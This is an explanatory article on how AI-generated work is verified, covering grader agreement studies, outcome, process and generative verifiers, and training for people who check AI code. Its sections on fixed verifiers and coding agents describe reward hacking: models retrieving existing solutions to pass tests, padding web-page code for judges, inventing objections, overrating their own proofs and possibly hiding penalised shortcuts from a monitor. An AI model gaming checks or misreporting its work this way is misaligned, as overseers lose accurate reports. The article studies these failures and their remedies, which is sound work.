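OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI-generated work with work by professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts see two unlabeled pieces of work and say which they prefer. Each comparison took more than an hour, so Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also trained an automated grader, which uses GPT-5.

A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's verdict H and the automated grader's verdict A, the agreement is

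agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Opposite preferences therefore score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader scored about 16 points above that and the experts about 21, so the gap of about five points between them is more significant than it looks. The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not handle them or was less reliable on them. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

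### Disagreement among experts

If experts often disagree, a grader can lose points for being right. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently finds the right answer with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708

This gives p ≈ 0.82. A perfect grader would agree with an expert only when the expert was right, so its agreement score would be about 82%. On the same assumptions, the automated grader, which scores 65.7%, is right about 74% of the time, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

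A grader's agreement with experts can be higher than the experts' agreement with one another. In this example, the perfect grader has an agreement score of 82%, although the experts agree with one another only 71% of the time. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) describes agreement between human raters as effectively a ceiling on the accuracy to expect from a model, but it also reports a model that agreed with the accepted answers more often than expert raters did when there were three possible grades. Expert disagreement does make good graders harder to tell apart. In the example, a perfect grader would be 26 points more accurate than GDPval's, but its agreement score would be only 17 points higher.

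The example also depends on every comparison having a right answer, which may not be true. GDPval's experts considered style and format as well as correctness, so some of their disagreements may be matters of taste. The experts may share mistakes, such as preferring a polished report with a wrong figure. A grader with the same preference would score well for agreeing with them.

Averaging several experts' verdicts reduces the effect of mistakes they don't share. In the tax law study, an automated grader ranked 59 statements in much the same order as their average human grades, although individual evaluators disagreed a lot.

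### Breaking the judgement into criteria

People may agree more if they judge narrow questions instead of a whole piece of work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to break each replication task into specific pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 in total. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, while an AI judge using OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66 per attempt.

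Starace and colleagues tested the judge against the verdicts of human experts. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. The researchers consider the judge a reasonable stand-in for a person. A score of 0.83 would be close to human performance if two experts gave the same verdict on these criteria 85% of the time, but well below it if they agreed 99% of the time.

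A judge's total score can be more reliable than its individual verdicts. With an average of 416 criteria per paper, a judge that is 84% accurate would get about 67 wrong. If it wrongly passed as many criteria as it wrongly failed, and they had similar weights, the total would barely change. A lenient judge would inflate the total. Even if the errors cancelled out, someone using the verdicts to repair the work would still have many wrong ones to deal with.

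Several 2026 projects also compare AI judges' verdicts with people's. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 human verdicts on individual criteria for research reports and the work of coding agents. Checking a judge against these verdicts can reveal errors on individual criteria that would cancel out in the total score.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared automated and human scores for answers to business questions. The automated score was within ten percentage points of a human grader's in 40% of cases, while two human graders' scores were that close to each other in 46.7%. Automated scores were 6.4 points higher on average. But experts who reviewed the automated grading rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Experts may therefore approve grades they would not have given themselves, so their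 approval is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scores.

Agreement was much higher in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that applies GDPval's agreement measure to pass-or-fail criteria. Its automated grader agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts, and people agreed with one another on 99.8%, compared with about 58% expected by chance. The grader still disagreed with people about 19 times as often as people disagreed with one another. The high agreement among people suggests that the criteria are clear, but a report could meet all of them and still be poor if they leave out something the client needs.

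## How machine verifiers are trained

Developers train a machine verifier on work that already has a verdict, adjusting the verifier until its verdicts match. They can then use it to pick the best of several answers, or use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Supplying rewards is the harder task, because the model being graded keeps changing in response to the grades.

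The methods below appeared between 2021 and 2026, and each one dealt with a weakness in the methods before it.

### Learning from the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 8,500 school mathematics problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a model write 100 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems. A program labelled a solution 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. The verifier was trained on these labels to estimate the probability that a given solution to a problem was correct. Verifiers trained on whether the final answer is correct are called outcome verifiers.

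An outcome verifier usually learns by minimising

loss = −[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

where y is the label. For a correct solution, the loss is about 0.1 if the verifier gives it a 90% chance of being right and 2.3 if it gives it a 10% chance, so confident mistakes cost the most.

For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. This raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Even a small verifier worked well with a large model, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

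The labels take little work to produce because nobody has to read the solutions, but they don't measure whether the reasoning is correct. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets a 1. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step.

The answer key can also be wrong. In one of the three sample problems printed in Cobbe and colleagues' paper, Tina has 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a program using this key would label every correct solution to this problem wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems have serious errors. Proofs often have no final answer to compare.

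### Learning from each step

A process verifier takes a problem and a solution divided into steps, and scores each step. It is trained with the same loss, summed over the steps. Developers often use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, since one bad step can ruin the rest.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label solution steps as good, neutral or bad. A process verifier trained on these labels beat an outcome verifier on competition mathematics. But labelling steps by hand is slow. At the 16 minutes per step that Hard2Verify's annotators needed for difficult proofs, 100,000 labels would take about 27,000 hours.

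Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to label steps without people. They cut a solution off after a step and had a model, the completer, finish it N times. If many of the continuations reach the right answer, the step was probably a good one. The method has two versions:

soft label = number of continuations that reach the right answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

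*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the method to a small calculation. Given x = 51,290 and y = 90,718, a model had to work out 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. Its answer for 3x was off by 100, and it carried the mistake into the total, which should have been 335,306. The table shows the model's steps with invented results for eight continuations, the number used in Math-Shepherd.

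| Step | Is it right? | Continuations that reach 335,306 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 153,770 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 2y = 181,436 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x + 2y = 335,206 | No, because 3x is wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, one continuation redid the first multiplication, so the hard label marks a wrong step as good. The next step is correct but gets a 0 because of the mistake before it. The labels measure how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, which can differ a lot from whether the step is valid.

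With only eight continuations, the hard label also depends heavily on chance. If the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the hard label for that step will be "good" 57% of the time. On a difficult problem where the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, the hard label for that step will be "bad" 66% of the time.

Despite this noise, the verifier was useful. The researchers trained it on hard labels, which were easier to fit into their software. When it chose among 256 solutions by the model LLaMA2-70B, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for a majority vote. With solutions by DeepSeek-67B, it beat the outcome verifier by only 1.7 points. Training with its rewards also raised the small model Mistral-7B's accuracy on the full set of problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome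 verifier's rewards raised it to 31.3%.

A five-step solution needs about 40 continuations, and the Math-Shepherd researchers labelled around 440,000 solutions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes the method as impractical for long tasks, where each continuation requires running the rest of the task. The method also requires a known final answer, so it can't label the steps of most proofs.

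### Writing out the check

Generative verifiers can explain in writing what is wrong with a proof, which a score such as 0.3 doesn't show. Developers can also train them on work that has no final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example in detail, the verifier that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built to train a proof-writing model.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier's input was the problem, the proof and these grading rules, and it had to list the proof's faults before giving a score. Its reward was

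R = R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5, and one that gives it 0 earns the full reward of 1.

The mathematicians' labels contained only scores, so this reward does not depend on whether the listed faults exist. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that may be zero. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a valid inequality and gives the proof 0 still earns a reward of 1. Training can then reinforce making up objections. The verdicts would look accurate on a benchmark, but anyone using the objections to repair the proof would work on the wrong line.

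### Checking the criticisms

To correct this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict the grades. It judges whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its own score, R_meta, became another factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The made-up objection in the example now earns 1 · 1 · 0 = 0. Because the factors are multiplied, the verifier needs both a correct score and a sound reason for it.

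The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the mathematicians' scores as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and its scores were also the training reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. Grades from mathematicians who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

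### Training the proof writer

The verifier's score s then became a reward for a model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this model to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an honest assessment, using the reward

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta)

R_score compares the model's score for its own proof with the verifier's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the written self-assessment. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming the output is correctly formatted.

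| Verifier's score for the proof | What the model says about its proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims a 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Admits a 0 and lists real faults | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Claims a 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Admits a 0.5 and lists real faults | 0.62 |
| 1 | Claims a 1 with sound reasons | 1 |

A model gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing the fault. But the formula compares the model's self-assessment with the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal fault and gives the proof a score of 1, a model that admits the fault and gives itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while a model that doesn't mention the fault can get 1. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about faults that the verifier can find.

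Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to programming in *ReVeal*. They argue that models rewarded only for the final result are unreliable at checking their own code, so they explicitly train models to check it.

### How the verifier and the proof writer improve each other

As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier makes several checks of each analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, or there are none, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

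The rule works better than a majority vote when faults are hard to detect. Suppose each analysis has a one-in-five chance of finding a certain fault. A majority vote among 16 analyses would probably accept the proof, but if the analyses are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds the fault. If the verifier can't detect the fault at all, more analyses don't help. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept similar proofs.

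In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give a rate of agreement. The proof writer starts each round as a copy of the newly trained verifier, so the two are more likely to miss the same errors.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

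These grades are good evidence that the whole system could write proofs at that level in late 2025, but they are weaker evidence about the verifier. The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed every check, and the model usually recognised the real faults in its other proofs, but those covered only four problems. The paper also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems when each proof had to be right at the first attempt. DeepSeek's own verifier graded that comparison, which favours a model trained to satisfy that verifier.

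### Verifiers learned as programs

Generative verifiers can read almost anything, but they are inconsistent. A program that does the same check every time is easier to trust, but writing one by hand takes a lot of work. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), language models write these programs from examples of AI outputs labelled right or wrong.

A model first writes several small sets of functions in the programming language Python. Each function checks one property, such as whether an answer agrees with its explanation, and normally an output passes only if it satisfies every function in the set. The system then picks the set with the highest priority and tries to improve it:

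priority = F1 + α · √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β · m + γ · f

F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. T counts all picks so far and t counts the picks of this set, so the square root favours sets that the search has picked less often. The variable m is the number of functions, and f is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tune α, β and γ for each task.

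In each step, the language model diagnoses a sample of the set's mistakes in one call and writes up to three revised sets in another. After 20 steps, the system returns the set with the highest F1. In the experiments, this set contained one to six functions.

The largest gain was for verifiers that GPT-5.4 wrote for a benchmark in which models call software functions. Their F1 rose from 30.1 to 85.1, but this score appears to come from the same examples that guided the search, so it may not carry over to new work. On a different model's answers to the same tasks, the verifiers scored 49.7 both before and after the search. Other verifiers transferred well. A set that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for an instruction-following benchmark rose from 29.4 to 81.5 and still scored 79.5 on the other model's answers, though none of these tests used new tasks.

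Some of the smaller gains may not reflect better verification. The model whose outputs were checked got 34.7% of the instruction-following tasks right. If F1 is averaged over right and wrong outputs, a verifier that accepts everything scores about 25.7 and one that rejects everything scores 39.5. These match GPT-5.4 mini's scores before and after the search, so its reported improvement of 13.8 points could be a switch from always accepting to always rejecting. The f term discourages such verifiers during the search but is not used in the final choice. Verifiers that reject everything were also a common failure in VerifierBench.

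The functions can help a model correct itself. When GPT-4.1 could run them on its drafts, its accuracy on the instruction-following tasks rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka selected the functions using labels for those same tasks, so the benefit on new tasks could be smaller.

### What a model learns from a fixed verifier

Every verifier described so far sometimes accepts wrong work. This is tolerable when someone is choosing among a few answers, but more serious in reinforcement learning, where training rewards anything the verifier accepts. A model that makes millions of attempts will find the verifier's weaknesses and be rewarded for exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking.

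Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that passes the verifier 95% of the time without solving the task. The other 99% are honest attempts, which solve the task 40% of the time and pass only when they do. If each round of training makes a type of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows by a factor of about 2.4 per round. After five rounds, shortcuts make up 43% of all attempts. The pass rate has risen from 41% to 64%, but the share of attempts that solve the task has fallen from 40% to 23%. This example shows how the reward can rise while the work gets worse, though it leaves out that real training also makes a model better at honest work.

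Cobbe and colleagues saw an early sign of the problem in 2021, in work that used no reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved as their verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then declined. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

### Evidence from coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, is the fullest account among recent papers. The team argues that a verifier should be practical to use at scale, faithful to what people want and robust to a model optimising against it, and that existing verifiers have at most two of these qualities. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of what people want. Language models can judge more of it but are easier to fool, and human experts are too slow.

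In one experiment, researchers trained a coding model using software tests as the verifier. The tests check only the finished code, so they don't distinguish a repair the model worked out from an existing solution it found. The model retrieved an existing solution in only about 4% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Training would therefore tend to encourage retrieval.

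The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward if it detects a known kind of shortcut. Between stages of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
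| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, so someone who looked only at the tests would choose it, but more than 40% of its passes involved a detected shortcut. Late in its training, the share of passes without a shortcut dropped sharply while the overall pass rate stayed high.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor that supplied the penalty was also used to determine which results were free of shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would count as honest work. It may also have flagged some attempts in which the model would have solved the task anyway, making the unmonitored model look worse than it was. An independent review of a sample of attempts would help settle both points.

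The Qwen Team saw similar behaviour when training a model to build web pages. Judges that looked at the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote more and more of it. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser didn't have this effect, and the model trained with it also did better on test tasks.

The team concludes from these results that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so verifiers have to improve along with them. The experiments show that some fixed verifiers fail and that better ones help, but they don't establish the general claim. The coding experiment also can't show how much the updates to the monitor's list contributed, because it only compares having a monitor with having none. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. This rules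 out a universal verifier but not a reliable one for a particular task. Barring software bugs, a more sophisticated proof is no more likely to get an error past Lean's rules, although a model could still exploit a formal statement that doesn't express what people meant. The claim that verifiers must keep improving is most convincing for work whose requirements nobody can fully write down.

### Updating the verifier

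The most direct remedy is to retrain or revise the verifier as the model changes, as DeepSeek and the Qwen Team do. There is good reason to do this even if the model isn't exploiting anything, since *Before the Rollout Ends* finds that learned verifiers of unfinished work can become less reliable when the agent or its supporting software changes.

A reviewer can usually add a shortcut to the list only after the model has begun using it. Penalizing a shortcut may also teach the model to hide it rather than stop using it, as Baker and colleagues warned in 2025.

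Revising a verifier can make it worse. The Qwen Team wrote five versions of the instructions for an AI agent that judges whole software projects. With the early versions, the agent often read the code without running it, or repaired faults before grading. Revisions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a more detailed fifth version lowered it to 59.6%.

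Some systems limit how a verifier can be revised. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a revised verifier keeps the definitions of its existing criteria, and a program rejects the revision if a new criterion has no effect on the score. The revision can still change how the criteria are combined, so an old criterion might stay on the list but lose its influence.

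### Held-out checks

Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them to test whether high rewards still reflect good work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests that try each feature of a program separately, then runs hidden tests that use the same features together, as a real user would. If an agent passes 95% of the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, it may have written code to satisfy the tests instead of the program's description. Combining features is also harder, so part of the gap could be ordinary mistakes.

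Hidden checks become less reliable as developers use them to make decisions. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers, tried 32 edits to itself and kept the four that improved its agreement with official labels on a set of validation tasks. If every edit had been useless but had a 10% chance of looking better by luck, it would have kept about three. The researchers set aside separate test tasks, which can show whether the four edits really helped.

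Held-out tests can show that a verifier has failed, but developers still have to work out why and fix it. If they add those tests to the training reward, they need new held-out tests.

### Fresh human labels

Both remedies depend on someone knowing which work is right. When a model labels the data, audits the labels and writes the new tests, a mistake it can't detect may remain after every round. The most direct way to find such mistakes is to have people judge the current model's work afresh.

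A modest random sample of the work that a verifier accepts can be enough to detect a problem. If 5% of the accepted work is wrong, a sample of 60 items has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Grading a Hard2Verify solution took 90 minutes, and at that rate each round of checking would take 90 hours. If the people checking catch only half of the errors, the chance of finding one falls to 78%. Machine critics such as OpenAI's CriticGPT may help them catch more. Correcting the verifier takes far more labels than detecting a problem, so the sample is better suited to deciding when to stop and investigate.

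People who use AI systems also produce verdicts as they work. The Qwen Team analysed conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, and counted replies such as requests to undo a change as signs of failure. Of the replies after the opening requests, 20.0% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. A model trained to make the disliked behaviour less likely scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%.

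These labels reflect what people wanted better than a test suite can, and new ones keep arriving as the model changes. However, the labels come from a language model's interpretation of engineers' replies, and engineers complain only about faults they notice. An error they miss counts as neutral or even a success, so training on this feedback can't teach a model to avoid it.

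## Practice environments for human checkers

People can learn from labelled work much as machine verifiers do. In a practice environment, they check work whose errors are already known, then find out which ones they caught and missed. Airport screeners and mammogram readers have long trained on known cases, as the next section describes. Most of the environments researchers have tested for AI-generated work teach programming, where running the code can show within seconds whether a student is right.

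### Planting bugs in a coding assistant's answers

Beginners' programming exercises give students little reason to check an AI assistant's code, because current models usually solve them. To give students a reason, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted bugs in the assistant's correct answers during an introductory course in the programming language C at the University of Auckland. Their system works in five steps:

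1. The student reads a task and describes the required program in ordinary English.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes the code, and the system runs it against hidden tests.
3. If the code fails, the student sees it unchanged, so the bug is a natural one.
4. If the code passes, the system sends it back to GPT-4o-mini with instructions to propose five faulty versions.
5. The system tries out the faulty versions and shows the student the first one that compiles and fails the tests.

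The student can then edit the code or write another prompt. A new prompt starts the process again, so asking the assistant to fix a seeded bug usually produces another seeded bug. If none of the five versions is usable, the student sees the correct code, which happened with about one in seven of the correct programs.

In one task, a C program has to find the position of the last zero in a list of numbers. Positions in C start at 0, so the last position in a list of five numbers is 4. A correct program starts at the last position, "size - 1", and works backwards until it finds a zero. One common seeded bug makes the program start at "size", one place past the end.

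For the list 4, 0, 7, 0, 5, the correct answer is 3. The faulty program starts by reading position 5, which is outside the list. C doesn't prevent this, so the program reads whatever is in memory there. If it finds a zero, it returns 5. Otherwise it moves into the list and returns 3, so a student who tries only one example may see nothing wrong. Adding " - 1" fixes the bug and takes four characters. That was also the median size of students' edits when the first code they received had a seeded bug, compared with 24 characters for natural bugs.

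### How students responded

Of the 1,037 students on the course, 917 took part. The data cover 2,636 sessions, each one student's attempt at one of five tasks. The table shows how students responded when the first code they received in a session had a bug.

| Response | Seeded bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Wrote another prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| Immediate success, all responses | 90% | 51% |
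| Immediate success after editing | 92% | 63% |
| Immediate success after another prompt | 88% | 43% |

The success rates after another prompt partly reflect the assistant's ability. A prompt counts as successful if the assistant's next program was correct before the system planted a bug in it, and if the previous program had a planted bug, the assistant had already solved the task once. The success rates after editing better measure what students could repair.

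Even those rates don't show that seeded bugs cause students to edit more or succeed more often. A seeded bug appears only after the assistant has written a correct program. Students who see one have therefore often written a clearer prompt or chosen an easier task, and their code is usually one small change away from working. On the hardest task, binary addition, 93% of the first programs had natural bugs, compared with 33% on counting negative numbers. The gap in success appeared within each of the four tasks with enough data, so the mix of tasks doesn't fully explain it. The gap in editing was clear in only two of them.

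The exercise also gave students more practice in locating and repairing bugs than in detecting them. The researchers warned students at the start that the assistant was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them the failed tests. Nearly all the code had a bug, so students got little practice in accepting correct work. An exercise in detection would hide the test results, mix in correct programs and score false alarms as well as bugs caught, much as Dong and colleagues did with planted scores for teaching videos.

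About 52% of the students in Pădurean and colleagues' study agreed that the bugs were easy to locate and fix, and many described the exercise as useful practice in debugging and reading code. These opinions are weak evidence of learning, and the study did not measure whether students became better at checking. The researchers propose comparing students who receive seeded bugs with students who don't, and later testing both groups on new problems.

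### Writing tests and explaining bugs

BugSpotter, an earlier exercise for the same kind of course, has students write a test that the faulty code fails instead of showing them one. In *BugSpotter*, Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024) give the example of a function that should add up the positive numbers in a list but adds up the negative ones instead. A student might propose the list 1, −2, 3 and predict that the faulty code will return −2 and a correct program will return 4. The system runs both programs and accepts the answer only if the outputs differ and the student predicted both correctly. A list containing only zeros would not work, because both programs return 0.

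A student has to predict both the faulty output and the correct one, so suspecting that something is wrong isn't enough to pass. The first prediction depends on understanding what the code does, and the second on understanding what the task requires.

In one system for generating debugging exercises, a language model writes ten faulty programs for each task, each with a corrected version. The system keeps a pair if the corrected program passes every test and the faulty one fails at least one. About half of GPT-4o's pairs met both conditions. For each of three tasks, the researchers randomly gave each of the 741 students in a class either a generated exercise or one written by an instructor. Students did about equally well on both kinds. This suggests that a model can supply suitable exercises, but it doesn't show whether they improve debugging.

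In *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured a gain with HypoCompass, a system in which the student plays a teaching assistant who helps simulated students with faulty programs. The student first writes a set of tests, then uses them to work out what is wrong with each program and picks an explanation from a list. The wrong explanations describe bugs that behave similarly in other programs. If the student picks the right explanation, the simulated student corrects the code and highlights the change. If not, the simulated student says it is confused and points to a case where the code behaves differently than it would if the explanation were right.

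Nineteen students took a test, used HypoCompass and took a second test within about an hour. Their scores rose by 11.7%, and they finished 13.6% faster. The gain was larger on questions about explaining bugs (15.8%) than on questions about choosing tests (6.1%). Both tests used bugs written by people, which differed from the bugs students had practised on, so the skill may have carried over to new bugs.

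However, the study had no control group, so students might have improved just because they had seen the format before. The second test also came too soon to show whether the gain lasted.

| Exercise | Student's task | Feedback | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs planted in an assistant's code | Repair the code or write a better prompt | Failed tests | Students' opinions only |
| BugSpotter | Write a test that exposes the bug | Whether the test and both predicted outputs are right | None measured |
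| HypoCompass | Write tests and choose an explanation | A corrected program, or a case that contradicts the explanation | 11.7% higher scores, with no control group |

### Supervising an agent whose mistakes pass the checks

Students in these exercises have good reason to think the code is wrong. In ordinary work, a checker first has to notice that there may be a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether 36 people who knew at least basic Python would notice. Each supervised a coding agent through two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed the required checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

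In a billing task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total but ignored them. If a member paid $50 and received a $50 refund, the total should have been $0, but the program gave $50. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, because the program handled cancellations correctly. Nine of the 12 participants who faced this defect resolved it. Only 1 of 12 resolved another defect, in which the program treated back-to-back classes in the same room as one class.

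Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Few of the failures came from not checking, since participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases, however, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, participants tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

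Professionals can also put too much trust in passing tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. Most of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### Why the second round went better

Participants saw the results for their first three programs before starting the second round. The table shows their progress on the silent defects in each round.

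| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved the defect | 28% | 51% |

People were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks were more useful. They also interpreted the evidence better. Participants who had evidence of a defect recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found clear improvements in recognising and resolving defects, but the increases at the two stages before recognition could be due to chance.

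The feedback may have taught participants that passing the required checks was not enough. One participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. But every participant received feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice with the interface. The three kinds of program also came in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed which task would have the silent defect. Some of the gain could also have come from participants becoming stricter, which would cause more false alarms about the correct programs.

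The improvement may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but a single success may be enough to make people less careful again.

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, and their average confidence on these tasks was about the same in both rounds. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although finding and fixing a defect takes time.

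More skilled programmers did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating work to agents may therefore give people little practice in checking it, perhaps because they rarely find out about the mistakes they accept.

### Learning how confident to be

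A practice environment could also teach people to judge how likely they are to be right. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without feedback or AI.

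All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match the model's accuracy, so most were below 10% or above 90%. The last group saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

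Novices were overconfident at first. The researchers measured calibration error by comparing the probabilities people gave with how often the cells were blasts, then averaging the squared gaps. If someone rates a set of cells as 90% likely to be blasts and 70% of them are, the gap is 20 percentage points. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, average error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, or from a typical gap of about 25 points to about 20. The other two groups didn't improve.

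People therefore learned most from the cautious display, even though it gave the least accurate picture of the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them. In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers statistically removed any uniform lowering of confidence and found almost no sign that people had learned which cells deserved more doubt.

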